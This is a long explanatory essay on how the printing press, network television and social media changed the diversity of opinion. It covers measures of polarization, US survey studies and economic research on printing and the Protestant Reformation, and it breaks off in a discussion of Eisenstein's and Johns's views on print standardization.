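# How the printing press, broadcast television and social media changed the diversity of opinion, and what this suggests about language models

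## What opinion diversity is and how a medium can change it

Opinion diversity is the degree to which the views in a population differ. It includes how many distinct positions people hold, how far apart those positions are, and how much the typical members of different groups disagree. Many people think new communication technologies change opinion diversity, but they disagree about the direction. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews proposes a simple scheme for these effects that is worth testing.

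Matthews calls a technology "diverging" if its spread makes people in a population differ more in their sense of reality, and "converging" if it makes them differ less. The printing press is his classic example of a diverging technology. Protestants could print in bulk what earlier heretics had to copy by hand, and scholars could compare texts and see where they contradicted each other. He also calls social media diverging, because ranking algorithms show each user a different picture of the world. His best example of a converging technology is American network television news from the 1950s through the 1990s. Only three companies competed (NBC, ABC and CBS), and with so few rivals none gained much by being different. Matthews devised these categories to argue that language models are converging, like television.

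He concedes that it leaves out a lot of detail. He notes that the press alone could not convert a mostly illiterate peasantry, and that the networks' consensus shifted along with the country's mood. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* made almost the same division in March 2026, in a passage that appears in *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, but he put radio beside television among the media that favor elites. A reader of the blog, J.W. Brewer, objected that American radio was cheap enough to produce that local stations could serve minority tastes, while in Britain the law kept everyone but the BBC off the air until the 1970s. If Brewer is right, radio had different effects in the two countries, more because of costs and law than because of the technology itself.

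Whether a medium makes people's opinions diverge or converge depends on which measure of diversity one uses, and different measures can give opposite results for the same population.

### Views published, views met, views held

A medium can change which views people publish, which views a given person meets, and which views that person ends up holding. Matthews's definition is about the views people hold, but his usual explanation is that people can reach more varied perspectives than before, and so their sense of reality splits. That inference may well be right in particular cases, but it can fail if people don't meet the perspectives they could reach, or if they meet them without changing their views.

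When ten new newspapers start up in a town that had only one, the range of published views grows. Readers who browse the papers encounter more disagreement, but those who read only the one that suits them may encounter less than when everyone shared a paper. Their own views may not change in either case, since people often choose a paper because of what they already think. Conversely, a national broadcaster with a monopoly may narrow the range of views available across the country while widening the range that reaches a farmer who had previously heard only his neighbors.

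In *Coming apart?*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica (2020) describe the same puzzle for choice in general. With a single television channel, rich and poor have to watch the same thing. With two shows, each might cater to one group. With thousands, personal quirks unrelated to income could drive most choices, and the groups might look more alike again. So they measured how accurately a computer could guess whether an American was rich or poor from the television shows that person watched. The accuracy barely changed between 1992 and 2016, even though the number of channels and shows grew enormously.

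### The measures

Research measuring the diversity of people's views usually starts from *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996). These sociologists complained that commentators inferred polarization from political conflict, which polarization was supposed to explain. They proposed measuring polarization directly, in several ways at once.

Counting distinct positions is a crude way to measure diversity, but historians often have nothing better. Each church or party adds one to the count, whether it has forty members or forty million. Counts are therefore better suited to measuring the diversity of published views than of the views people hold.

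Variance is the workhorse. Take each person's distance from the average view, square it, and average the squares:

variance = average of (x − mean)²

Variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, rises as the opinions of typical pairs of people get further apart. It differs from extremity. In *Public Ideological Polarization*, Pattison (2025) gives the example of a survey question about support for slavery. Nearly everyone would strongly oppose it, so the answers would be extreme but there would be almost no disagreement. On a scale with fixed ends, variance is highest when half the population is at each end.

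Variance does not reveal whether people have gathered into two camps. For that, DiMaggio and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how peaked or flat a distribution is:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ (standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Kurtosis is 0 for a normal bell curve and above 0 for a sharp single peak. It approaches −2 as opinion separates into two equal peaks with nobody in between. Two camps can have the same kurtosis whether they are close together or far apart, so the measure complements variance but cannot replace it.

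The partisan gap is the distance between the average views of two parties' supporters. It is easy to understand but doesn't show how much views vary within each party.

Sorting is the alignment of views with each other and with identities, so that knowing one predicts the rest. DiMaggio and colleagues explained its importance with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks each side by tossing a coin. Each issue would look as polarized as possible, but people who disagreed on abortion would often agree on taxes, so no lasting camp could form. They expected such a world to have gridlock but no civil strife. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) point out in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* that sorting can also mislead anyone who tracks the partisan gap. If voters get better at working out which party agrees with them,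 the gap between the parties widens even if nobody changes their mind about anything.

Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Pollsters usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" on which respondents rate each party. It can rise even when people's policy views don't change.

### Why the measures disagree

One formula accounts for much of the confusion in this field. Divide a population into groups, and its variance splits exactly into two parts:

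total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

The within-group part is the average of the groups' variances, weighted by group size. The between-group part is the average squared distance from each group's mean to the overall mean, also weighted by group size. The law of total variance states that these two parts add up to the total variance.

For example, suppose two equally large groups hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of group A is at 2 and half at 6, so its average is 4. Half of group B is at 4 and half at 8, so its average is 6. The overall mean is 5. Everyone is 2 points from their own group's average, so the within part is 2² = 4. Each group's average is 1 point from the overall mean, so the between part is 1² = 1, and the total is 5.

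Some years later, everyone in A is at 3 and everyone in B is at 7. Everyone agrees with the rest of their group, so the within part is 0. The group averages are now 2 points from the overall mean, so the between part and the total are both 4.

| Measure | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct positions | 4 | 2 | Convergence |
| Total variance | 5 | 4 | Convergence |
| Gap between group averages | 2 | 4 | Polarization |
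| Kurtosis | −1.36 | −2 | Polarization (two sharper peaks) |

A population can hold fewer distinct opinions and still be splitting in half, so counting opinions and comparing groups can give different but correct accounts of the same change.

If two groups each had their own newspaper with a firm editorial line, opinions might become more alike within each readership but less alike between the two. This change could be called "converging" or "diverging", depending on whether one compares readers of the same paper or the two readerships.

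The count and the total variance matter more to someone worried about lost ideas, while differences between groups probably matter more to someone worried about conflict. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg studied many countries and found that only a small part of a country's cultural variety lies between ethnic groups, but that civil conflict is more likely where culture and ethnicity overlap more.

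### Fifty years of American attitudes

In the United States, surveys have run long enough to show how these measures diverge in practice. Most of the work uses the General Social Survey, which has included many of the same questions since 1972.

DiMaggio and colleagues combined the General Social Survey with the National Election Survey, covering the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found little of the polarization that commentators took for granted. On women's role in the family, variance fell from 6.28 to 6.12 between 1977 and 1994 while kurtosis rose from −0.32 to −0.10, which indicates that people were gathering around one (liberal) position. Abortion was the only issue on which opinion polarized by every measure. Its variance rose from 5.19 to 5.96, and the two camps became more distinct. When they compared groups, such as young and old, black and white, or graduates and non-graduates,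 they found forty-six significant trends toward agreement and only a handful away from it.

Republicans and Democrats were the exception. Their averages moved apart on ten of eighteen measures, usually because both parties moved in the same direction at different speeds. The data end in 1994, before Fox News launched and before most Americans had used the web, so neither could have started this divergence. Evans (2003) repeated the analysis with newer surveys in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?* and again found little evidence of general polarization.

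Bertrand and Kamenica covered the period up to 2016 with a different measure, which they call cultural distance. They trained a program on 70 percent of the respondents in a given year, then had it guess which of two groups each remaining person belonged to. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and more accurate guesses mean that the groups are further apart. Using answers to 83 survey questions, the program could tell liberals from conservatives 68.5 percent of the time in 1976, 74.2 percent in 1996 and 81.0 percent in 2016. They left out questions about party and presidential vote, which would have made the groups too easy to tell apart. Questions on marriage, sex, abortion and religion contributed a good deal, while those on civil liberties contributed nothing.

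Most other differences between groups did not grow. The program's accuracy in telling men from women by their attitudes fell from 73.1 to 69.2 percent, and in telling whites from non-whites from 80.1 to 75.4 percent. Rich and poor Americans grew somewhat further apart in their attitudes, but not in the media they consumed, what they bought or how they spent their time. Even liberals and conservatives became no easier to tell apart by what they watched, read and bought between 1994 and 2009, the years with usable data.

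That last result needs some care because the method doesn't measure how different two choices are. In 2001 the programs that best separated liberals from conservatives included college football, the Academy Awards and *Will & Grace*. By 2009 the top three were all on Fox News. Bertrand and Kamenica acknowledge that most people would call that a bigger divide, but the score hardly changed. In the worked example above, groups A and B never share a position, before or after, so a computer program could guess everyone's group perfectly both times and its score would not change.

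Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, used a measure closer to the variance formula. For each of 76 questions, they computed the chance that two randomly chosen Americans would give different answers. The average across all the questions stayed between 0.48 and 0.50 from 1972 to 2016, with a shallow dip in the early 1990s. On a yes-or-no question, going from 0.50 to 0.48 means going from an even split to roughly 60–40, so the range is wider than it sounds. They also divided the population in eleven ways, including by sex, race, income, region and party, and found that between 1 and 3 percent of the disagreement lay between groups. Nearly all of it was among people in the same group, even when the groups were political parties.

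The party share was flat until the mid-1990s, rose slowly in the late 1990s, then faster in the 2000s, and reached its highest point in 2016. In the journal version of *The Cultural Divide*, which uses data up to 2018, Desmet and Wacziarg (2021) reported that divides by religion and political orientation had widened, while those by sex and between urban and rural residents had stayed flat or shrunk.

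Party and ideology account for very little of the disagreement on a typical question, yet a program can identify a conservative four times in five because small differences add up. In 2009, knowing whether someone watched *The O'Reilly Factor*, the most revealing single show, allowed a correct guess about ideology 57 percent of the time, and knowing every show the person watched raised that to 71 percent. Desmet and Wacziarg miss this accumulation because they take questions one at a time. Bertrand and Kamenica capture it, but they make two heavily overlapping populations sound like separate groups.

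### Did people move, or did the labels?

All of these party and ideology figures rely on labels that people choose for themselves, so sorting could produce the whole trend. For example, Southern conservatives who left the Democrats for the Republicans widened the partisan gap without changing their opinions. In *Partisans without constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) interpreted the evidence of the time in roughly this way. In their view, attitudes had become no more variable over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan.

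Researchers can avoid the problem by ignoring labels and letting an algorithm find the camps. *Latent Polarization* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2025) does this with American answers to the World Values Survey. The distance between the camps was already high forty years ago and has stayed fairly stable. But the difference between the two parties' voters has grown since the 1990s and is now approaching that distance. On this account, the parties have come to match a division that already existed.

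Young and colleagues used a similar technique on fourteen policy questions from the election surveys and got a different result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between their two clusters rose 64 percent, from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came between 2008 and 2020. The spread of views inside each cluster did not change. They also found more sorting. According to a University of Cambridge summary, by 2024 the left was 31.5 percent further in the liberal direction and the right was 2.8 percent further in the conservative direction.

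The findings most likely conflict because the studies asked different questions. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New — But Its Alignment With Political Divisions Is*, an earlier version of the work on latent polarization found that religion separated the American camps most, followed by trust and civic participation. Young and colleagues asked about health insurance, government jobs, racial inequality and abortion. Deep values could easily stay the same while opinions on policy changed.

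Pattison measured polarization by combining the spread of answers on each issue with the correlation between issues, and found that it had risen on most topics since the 1990s. Most of the rise came from greater disagreement in general. In most areas the growing distance between the parties did not explain the rise, though it did drive the change on race and welfare. On law enforcement, almost all of the growth occurred within the parties.

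Political identity has become a much better guide to Americans' attitudes, while sex, race and place mostly have not. So more has changed than the labels, but Americans have not become more divided along every line. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which new media simply fragment a population, because general fragmentation should have widened the differences between city and country as well as those between left and right.

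### Isolating the effect of a medium

Researchers cannot identify a cause from trends like these alone. The rise that Young and colleagues found began in 2008. According to the University of Cambridge summary, that was also the year of the financial crisis, Barack Obama's arrival and the opening of Apple's App Store. A chart of polarization over time is equally consistent with any of these being the cause. Researchers have three main ways to get better evidence of causation.

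An instrumental variable changes how likely people are to use a medium but doesn't affect their opinions in any other way. Suppose hills block a television signal, so that 80 percent of households watch in open country but only 30 percent watch behind the hills, and average views in the two areas differ by 1 point on the 0–10 scale. The hills reduce viewing by 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of watching is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 points. If hilly districts are also poorer or more devout, some of the difference in views may come from poverty or religion rather than television, and the 2-point estimate is unreliable.

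A staggered roll-out, in which a medium reaches some places before others, lets researchers compare places that have the medium with similar places that don't yet. If opinion moves 3 points over five years in a town with an early transmitter, and 2 points in a similar town still waiting for one, the researcher attributes the extra point to television. This assumes that opinion in both towns would have moved by the same amount without television. Researchers can check whether it moved similarly in earlier years, but not whether it would have continued to. Both designs can be natural experiments, in which an accident of history or geography takes the place of random assignment.

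In a randomized trial, the researcher randomly assigns some people to leave a platform or get a different feed, while the rest carry on as usual. Because only chance separates the groups at the start, no other design gives such strong evidence about cause. But trials tend to last weeks, and they change the medium for some people while everyone around them keeps the old one. They can show effects on the views a person meets and holds, but they provide little evidence about what a whole society publishes after living with a medium for thirty years. Historical designs are usually the only way to study that.

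Whatever a study's design, an effect on the average view is different from an effect on diversity. A campaign that moves everyone 1 point to the right shifts the mean but leaves the variance and the partisan gap unchanged. If a medium moves left-wing users 1 point left and an equal number of right-wing users 1 point right, its average effect is zero, but the gap between the two groups widens by 2 points.

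## Cheap printing and the entry of new religious voices, 1450–1600

In 1500 nearly everyone in Western Europe belonged to one church, and by 1600 the population was divided among several. Historians have long disagreed about how much the printing press contributed to this division. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) quotes Bernd Moeller's verdict, "No printing, no Reformation". In a classic history of the book, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called the idea that the press produced the Reformation a "ridiculous thesis".

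If the press did contribute, it most likely did so by lowering the barrier to entry. People the Church would once have silenced could now publish at a price many buyers could afford.

### From cheap copies to a mass movement

A scribe does the same work for every copy. A printer does much of the work only once, in setting the type, and spreads that cost over the whole run:

cost per copy = (cost of setting the type ÷ number of copies) + paper and presswork

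*New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), a preliminary draft, gives figures for the cost of copying and printing in the 1480s. A good scribe could charge 1 florin to copy twenty pages. The Ripoli press spent 3 florins to typeset twenty pages of Plato's dialogues and printed almost 1,000 copies. Typesetting therefore cost about 0.003 florins per copy, roughly one three-hundredth of the scribe's fee, though the printer still had to pay for paper and presswork.

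The same two economists report in an LSE article that book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for over a century after Gutenberg, or about 90 percent in a hundred years. After they adjusted for changes in content and format, the decline was 1.7 percent a year, or a little over 80 percent in a century. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500. By then, printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years.

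At first, very little of this threatened the Church. Most of the books were religious works in Latin, and the Church was among the printers' biggest customers. It ordered papal bulls, liturgical books, indulgences (certificates it sold to reduce the punishment for sins) and propaganda against the Turks. Europe had cheap printing for more than sixty years before the Reformation, so low prices alone did not make religious opinion diverge.

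In October 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor of theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated ninety-five theses against indulgences. Over the next few years he and his allies spread their views mainly through short pamphlets. A typical one ran to about eight pages, so it was cheap to buy and easy to hide. Luther often wrote in German to reach people who couldn't read Latin. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found that religious printing in the vernacular rose sharply right after 1517. The rise was largest in Protestant cities, but it happened in Catholic ones too.

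Pamphlets spread mainly because printers copied each other. Carting paper between towns was expensive and there was no copyright, so a printer who got hold of a popular pamphlet typeset it again and sold it locally. Luther had circulated his theses privately, yet editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel. Between 1517 and 1520, his thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies, or about 10,000 each. If a normal run was around 1,000 copies, as with the Plato, that would mean about ten printings per title. Luther did not have to pay for these editions or know the printers.

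Reprinting also made suppression much harder. Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance, publicly burned Luther's works in 1521, but printers elsewhere could still make more. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of today's Germany and some of its neighbors, consisted of many principalities and self-governing cities, each with its own authorities. Printing fell outside guild rules, and governments mostly began to restrict religious printing only after they saw its effects. Catholic writers were slow to answer in kind. They published much of their propaganda in Latin and had no common strategy until the Council of Trent opened in 1545.

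### Dissenters without a press

Others had made Luther's complaints before him. John Wyclif, an English theologian who died in 1384, attacked greedy clergy and wanted Christianity to return to scripture. The Lollards spread his ideas. In Prague, Jan Hus preached against the sale of indulgences and wanted lay people to be the equals of priests. The Church burned him at the stake in 1415. His followers survived in Bohemia, but neither movement spread across Europe as Luther's did.

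Becker and colleagues conclude in their 2016 survey that demand for reform had existed for at least a couple of centuries, so it can't by itself explain why the Reformation came when it did. The press is an obvious candidate for what had changed. Before printing, a Lollard who wanted a hundred copies of a tract had to pay for each to be written out by hand, and every copy the authorities seized was expensive to replace.

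But the comparison involves only a few movements, and they differed in much more than their access to a press. Luther was protected by Frederick the Wise, the powerful ruler of Saxony, who refused to send him to Rome for trial. The emperor also had Ottoman armies to worry about. The survey cites Murat Iyigun, who found that Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by a quarter, which gave Protestants time to establish themselves. Because comparing Luther with Hus can't separate these causes from the effect of printing, a better test is to compare towns with and without a press during the same decades.

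### Rubin's comparison of cities

The economist Jared Rubin recorded whether each of 756 cities in Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the simplest comparison, 30 percent of the cities with a press were Protestant by 1600, compared with 35 percent of those without.

However, printers had settled where the customers were, often in large cities, university towns and the seats of bishops. Towns with a bishop were less likely to turn Protestant, so the Church's demand for printing could hide any effect of the press in spreading Protestantism. Rubin therefore adjusted for population, universities, bishops, self-government, trade connections, region and distance from both Wittenberg and Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. After these adjustments, cities with a press were more likely to be Protestant in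 1560 and 1600, but no more likely in 1530.

Rubin could not adjust for everything, especially literacy before printing. Literate towns attracted printers, but many of the people who could read were churchmen with reasons to resist reform. So he used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable for whether it had a press. A small group of printers, many of whom had worked with Gutenberg, kept the method of casting metal type secret, and printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. He estimated that doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points.

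| | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 756 cities that were Protestant | 11% | 29% | 34% |
| Effect of a press, adjusting for city characteristics (percentage points) | 0.1 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz (percentage points) | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |

The effects in the table come from between 200 and 361 cities, because Rubin had to leave out regions such as Italy and England where every city had the same religion. In the published version, *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Rubin concluded that an early press raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by "at minimum 29 percentage points".

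The 2012 figures are too uncertain to support "at minimum". The central estimate for 1600 is 28.7 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to about 56. A different statistical method gave a slightly negative effect for that year, which Rubin could not distinguish from zero. He also tested whether the Mainz method was needed for 1600 and did not find that it was, so the smaller estimate of 11 points may be just as good. The estimate for 1530 is much more precise, ranging from roughly 33 to 71 points. The evidence that printing helped Protestantism break through is therefore stronger than the evidence that it determined which cities were Protestant in 1600.

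These estimates are also most informative about small towns, which were more likely to get a printer if they were near Mainz. Cologne and Nuremberg were big enough to attract printers wherever the technology had started.

### Could distance from Mainz matter in other ways?

The method works only if being near Mainz affected a city's religion through printing alone. Mainz was the seat of an archbishop who helped elect the emperor, so its neighbors might have differed in wealth or in loyalty to the Church. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities governed themselves, had a bishop, lay on water, belonged to the Hanseatic League of trading towns or were close to Wittenberg. It also did not predict how fast cities grew in the fifteenth or sixteenth century, although the economist Jeremiah Dittmar had found a link with sixteenth-century growth in other data. These checks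 are reassuring, but they can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, such as how many townspeople could read in 1450.

Another difficulty is that towns near Mainz were also near other towns with presses, so they could get pamphlets even without a printer of their own. The estimate for a local press would then include some of the influence of neighboring presses. This would still be an effect of printing, but 52 points would overstate the effect of one town's press. Rubin got broadly similar results when he counted any press within ten or twenty miles, though distance from Mainz was a weaker predictor of having a press that close.

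### Why the number of printers mattered

Rubin's data record only whether a city had a press. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied the effect of competition among a city's printers. They collected records of all known books and pamphlets printed in Europe between 1454 and 1600, and identified the firms from printers' inscriptions in the books. In their 2017 draft, the data cover more than 295,000 publications from over 200 cities. About 40 percent of the cities with printing had a single firm, and a little over 20 percent had five or more.

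Most religious authors left no record of which side they were on. Dittmar and Seabold trained a program on the titles of works by 459 authors whose faith was known. Titles in this period were long and descriptive, and one containing "sacrament of the altar", for example, was probably Catholic. The program identified the faith of the known authors correctly 86 percent of the time, and Dittmar and Seabold used it to classify the rest.

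There were two reasons to expect competition among printers to matter. First, city councils across Germany were initially hostile to reform, and they were also good customers. A town's only printer could lose the council's business, or gain a new rival, if he published Luther. In towns with several firms, one usually had the council's work and the others had less to lose. Second, competing printers needed something different to sell. All five major firms in Strasbourg printed Protestant works, even Johann Grüninger's, though he was a committed Catholic. In Erfurt, Johann Knappe published both Luther and the papal bull condemning him.

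Dittmar and Seabold studied 191 German-speaking cities, comparing those in the same area and adjusting for size and earlier output. Cities with at least two printers in the decade before the Reformation produced about 265 more Protestant titles between 1518 and 1554 than cities with only one, but only about 3 more Catholic titles. Having a single press made a city more likely to publish at least 25 Protestant titles, but the largest producers tended to be cities with several firms.

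A city might have had many printers because its people were curious and argumentative, and such people might have welcomed Luther anyway. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of master printers, after which agreements to limit competition often collapsed and newcomers moved in. In Venice the two largest printers formed a syndicate in 1480, but both died within a year and it dissolved. *New media, competition and growth* (2015), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that a death badly damaged the printer's own firm but increased the city's total output.

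Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as an instrument for competition, because the timing of a death is largely accidental. They looked at deaths between 1508 and 1517, before anyone could have been reacting to Luther, and adjusted for the number of printing firms in each city over the previous decade. Each death was associated with about one additional firm, and each additional firm with about 134 more Protestant titles and 56 more Catholic ones. They concede that they can't consistently rule out an equal effect on Protestant and Catholic titles.

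If competition among printers also produced extra Catholic titles, readers would have had more books from both sides to choose from. Had it helped only the Protestants, it might have replaced one orthodoxy with another. The argument was probably cheaper to follow too, since the LSE article reports that book prices in a city fell by 25 percent when another printer set up there.

Cities that printed more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 were also more likely to pass a law establishing the Reformation by 1554. A one-standard-deviation increase in this early output was associated with a 6 to 9 percentage point increase in that likelihood. This figure is only a correlation, but Dittmar and Seabold report that the link between printing and legal change also held when they used printers' deaths to test it.

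### Readers, preachers and friends

Literacy in Central Europe was under 10 percent, according to *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020), but printed material also reached people who could not read. Broadsheets carried crude pictures mocking the pope, peddlers called out the titles, and those who could read did so aloud in public places.

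The most important readers were probably priests. In many towns, a small group of educated clergy read the new ideas and then preached them from pulpits they already held. In Augsburg, for example, evangelical preaching began in 1520, after a wave of pamphlets. Print and preaching therefore work together as an explanation for the spread of these ideas, since print could carry an argument across the Empire in weeks and preachers could make it matter to people who would never own a book.

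Personal contact with Luther is a more serious rival. Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, who include Rubin, reconstructed Luther's network up to the end of 1522 from 234 letters, his travels and the home towns of students at Wittenberg. Of the towns with any such contact, 36 percent were Protestant by 1530, compared with 6 percent of the others. idw's *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread* (2025), a press release about the research, separates the types of contact:

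| Type of contact | Protestant by 1530, with contact | Protestant by 1530, without |
|---|---|---|
| Luther visited the city | 50% | 16% |
| The town sent students to Wittenberg | 38% | 7% |

Konstanz and Überlingen illustrate how contact with Luther and Wittenberg could spread reform. The two towns are eight miles apart, on opposite sides of Lake Constance. Both were small and self-governing, and neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz had a Catholic bishop, which should have made reform less likely, but it had exchanged two letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg after 1517. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the council. Konstanz turned Protestant in 1527 and drove out its bishop. Überlingen, which had sent no students and received no letters, arrested visiting Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic.

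The raw percentages almost certainly exaggerate Luther's influence, because a town already interested in the new theology would have been more likely both to send students to Wittenberg and to adopt the Reformation. Becker and colleagues counted only contacts from before 1523, when the first towns formally adopted reform, so the reforms can't have caused the letters. They also point out that Luther wrote to places that opposed him, including Leipzig and Mainz. Neither point rules out the possibility that a town's earlier interest led to both its contact with Luther and its adoption of the Reformation.

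Luther's personal contacts explain only part of the Reformation's spread, according to Monash University's *This social network changed the world as we know it*. For them to explain all of it, far too many towns would have had to convert because of Luther personally. The researchers' simulations fit better when his contacts started the movement in scattered places and it then spread to neighbors along trade routes. Wurpts, Corcoran and Pfaff likewise found in *The Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe* that the Reformation spread through ties among Hanseatic towns.

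Networks could also hold reform back. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin's survey describes a study by Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff in which student links to the strongly Catholic universities of Cologne and Louvain reduced a town's odds of reform by 41 percent.

The effects of print and personal ties are hard to separate because Luther used both at once. Pamphlets reached nearly every part of Central Europe within a few years, so they don't explain well why one town converted and the next did not. They may still explain why there was a movement for Blarer to join. Comparisons between towns tend to miss any effect that print had everywhere. Hus, who died before the printing press was invented, also had devoted followers and students, so personal ties alone may not explain Luther's success.

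### Princes and the lasting map

Rulers had their own reasons to break with Rome. According to Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, secular authorities acquired enormous wealth from closed monasteries. Defying a Catholic emperor was dangerous, but a lord was safer if powerful neighbors had already committed themselves. Cantoni (2011), in *Adopting a New Religion*, argues that this is why territories near Wittenberg converted first. In the published version of that paper, as reported in the 2016 survey, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of neighboring princes who had converted made a lord 17 percentage points more likely to follow.

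Most princes became involved late, however. Becker, Hsiao and colleagues say that princes put little pressure on cities in the 1520s, and that the movement had no clear political backing until a Protestant alliance declared itself to the imperial assembly at Augsburg in 1530. By then about a tenth of German cities were Protestant. The early breakthrough is therefore more plausibly due to pamphlets, preachers and personal ties, and much of what followed to rulers.

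This order of events would explain why Rubin's estimated effect of having a press by 1500 shrinks from 52 points in 1530 to 29 in 1600. But more towns acquired presses during the century, so an early press would have mattered less anyway. Rubin mentions both possibilities.

### What diverged

Before 1517, two cities picked at random from Rubin's sample would almost always have had the same official church. The chance that one would be Protestant and the other Catholic was about 20 percent in 1530, 42 percent in 1560 and 45 percent in 1600, close to the maximum of 50 percent possible with two categories. The measured divergence would be greater if the data separated Lutherans from Calvinists and Anglicans.

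These are the official religions of cities, not the beliefs of their residents. Some princes established a Protestant church against the popular will, and others blocked one that their subjects wanted. In a newly Lutheran town, devout Catholics and people with no preference both count as Protestants.

The end of the Catholic Church's monopoly did not leave everyone free to choose their religion. Protestants soon began to split into rival churches and sects, and rulers responded by imposing a single church on each territory, often with themselves at its head. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg made it the general rule in the Holy Roman Empire that a territory followed its ruler's religion, with exceptions for some cities that Catholics and Lutherans had to share.

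The number of churches in Western Europe thus grew from one to a handful, plus some small persecuted sects. Most of the visible increase in variance was between territories. Saxons now disagreed with Bavarians about salvation, the pope and the Mass, but people in the same Saxon parish still heard the same doctrine every Sunday and increasingly learned it from the same printed books.

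## Standard texts and common languages: how print also made people more alike

Copies of a printed book were more or less identical. Handwritten copies had always differed because each scribe made his own mistakes, so a reader in Leipzig could not be sure that a colleague in Paris had the same words. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968), in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, argued that scholars had badly neglected the consequences of this change. She called her ideas "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky", but developed them into *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), which is still the account that other historians build on or attack.

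### One book for many readers, many books for one reader

One of Eisenstein's examples of standardization is the list of errata. Erasmus, the Dutch scholar who edited the Greek New Testament, could publish a list of the mistakes in one of his books because readers everywhere would find them in the same places. When Jerome translated the Bible into Latin around the year 400, every copy of his work had different mistakes, so a single list would not have worked. Print could also standardize a mistake. In 1631 the authorities fined the printers of the "wicked Bible", which left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery.

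The same thing happened to maps, diagrams, dictionaries and musical notation. Specimen books made people's handwriting more alike, and pattern books did the same for their clothes and furniture.

But Eisenstein disagreed with the historian of science George Sarton, who wanted to talk less about the spread of books and more about standardization. She thought many people reading the same text was different from one person reading many texts, and printing made both much easier.

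Suppose ten scholars in ten towns each own one manuscript about Africa, and all ten manuscripts disagree. A printer then publishes all ten, and every scholar buys the set. The scholars now all read the same things, but each reads ten accounts of Africa instead of one.

Printers reproduced Ptolemy's second-century maps alongside twelfth-century world maps, although sailors had long had more accurate charts that few other people saw. Readers who owned several incompatible maps had a reason to work out which was right. According to Eisenstein, scholars who had once spent their lives writing commentaries on a single text began to check books against one another. In a passage from her 1979 book that A Working Library reproduces, she added that published work stayed available for correction, so each generation could improve on the last instead of hunting for scattered fragments.

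On this account, print first exposes disagreements and may later help to settle them. How long that takes depends on whether readers can tell good evidence from bad, and often they could not. In 1463 Marsilio Ficino translated a collection of mystical writings that he and others took for the wisdom of ancient Egypt. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500, and many more followed before scholars showed that the compilation dated from the third century AD.

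### Who made printed books trustworthy?

Adrian Johns, a historian of science, thinks Eisenstein credited the press with qualities that early printed books did not have. According to a summary of his book *The Nature of the Book* (1998), by about 1525 unauthorized printers were producing Luther's German Bible ninety times as fast as his own printers. Publishers also made sloppy copies of Galileo's drawings of the moon, and for decades astronomers struggled to find a reliable edition.

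Some authors went to great lengths to avoid this. *The Nature of the Book*, The Austin Chronicle's review of Johns, describes how the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe printed his observations himself and delivered them by hand to noblemen and universities. His books were reliable because he controlled every step, which few other authors could afford to do.

Most authors needed institutions, and Johns's main example is the Royal Society, the club of experimental scientists founded in London in 1660. According to the reading notes in Whiki's *Johns 1998*, the Society copied the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's book trade, by keeping a register of who had discovered what and when. It also asked one or more members to read a new book and report back, and the rest relied on their judgment. According to *The Printing Press as Metaphor* (Graham 2016), Johns's view is that people had to make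 print stable because the technology did not.

Eisenstein may also have made manuscripts sound more chaotic than they were. The historian Anthony Grafton pointed out in a 1980 review (quoted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*) that a fifteenth-century author prepared one approved master copy and gave it to either a scribe or a printer, so print barely changed the author's part in publishing.

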